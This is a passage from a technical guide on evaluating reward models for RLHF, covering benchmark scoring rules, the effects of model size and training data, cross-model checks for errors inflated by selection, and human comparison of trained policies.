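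Malik and colleagues built a public test of this kind from 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.8, violet 1.8 and brown 1.5. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because red and violet differ by 1.2 while violet and brown differ by only 0.3.

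Among the leading models in 2025, scores on this test ranged from 67 to 91 out of 100, and the model with the highest overall score on the benchmark got 81. Small models do far worse. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored between 4 and 13. Training data also affects the score. The best 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 62 with one dataset, 56 with another and 88 with both.

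Some evaluations leave ties out, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which drops that part of the benchmark because it doesn't fit the study's setup. When reward models can declare ties, the scoring rule can change their ranking. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, one model rises from seventh place to second when the ranking ignores its ties instead of counting them as wrong. Developers should therefore choose the scoring rule before comparing reward models.

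### Agreement between reward models

A developer can estimate how much of a high score is luck by training two reward models on separate samples of the labels. The first model chooses the best of 16 responses, and the second scores that choice. In the earlier example with random errors, the first model would score its choice at 1.97, and the second would score it at 1.58 on average. The difference of 0.39 came from selecting for the first model's errors.

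If the difference grows as the policy trains, the policy is moving towards responses the labels don't cover. The developer should then stop, collect comparisons between the policy's current responses, and retrain. Averaging several reward models also helps, but only with errors they don't share. Duan and colleagues averaged three models trained on the same data from different random starting points, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. Like the earlier methods that rely on several models, this check misses any bias the models share.

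### Human judgment of the policy

The final check is to have people compare the policy's responses with those from the starting model and earlier versions, because better reward models don't reliably produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on their newer benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with results from best-of-16 sampling, but much more weakly with results from reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues measured the policies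 on standard benchmarks, so these results don't show which responses people would prefer.

If the reward score keeps rising while the policy's win rate with human raters stalls or falls, the developer should go back to the last version that people preferred, then raise β or collect new comparisons before training further. If people complain about one feature, such as length, the developer should use the known ties to measure how much that feature raises the reward model's score.

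Confirming that a trained policy beats its starting model 55% of the time takes about 270 votes, as many as confirming a 55% preference within a single pair of responses. Duan and colleagues compared their policy with its starting model by having two experts judge 50 pairs. On average the policy won 51%, lost 31% and tied 18%, but a 20-point lead on so few pairs has a standard error of about 9 to 12 points. One expert also called 6% of the pairs ties, while the other called 30% ties.
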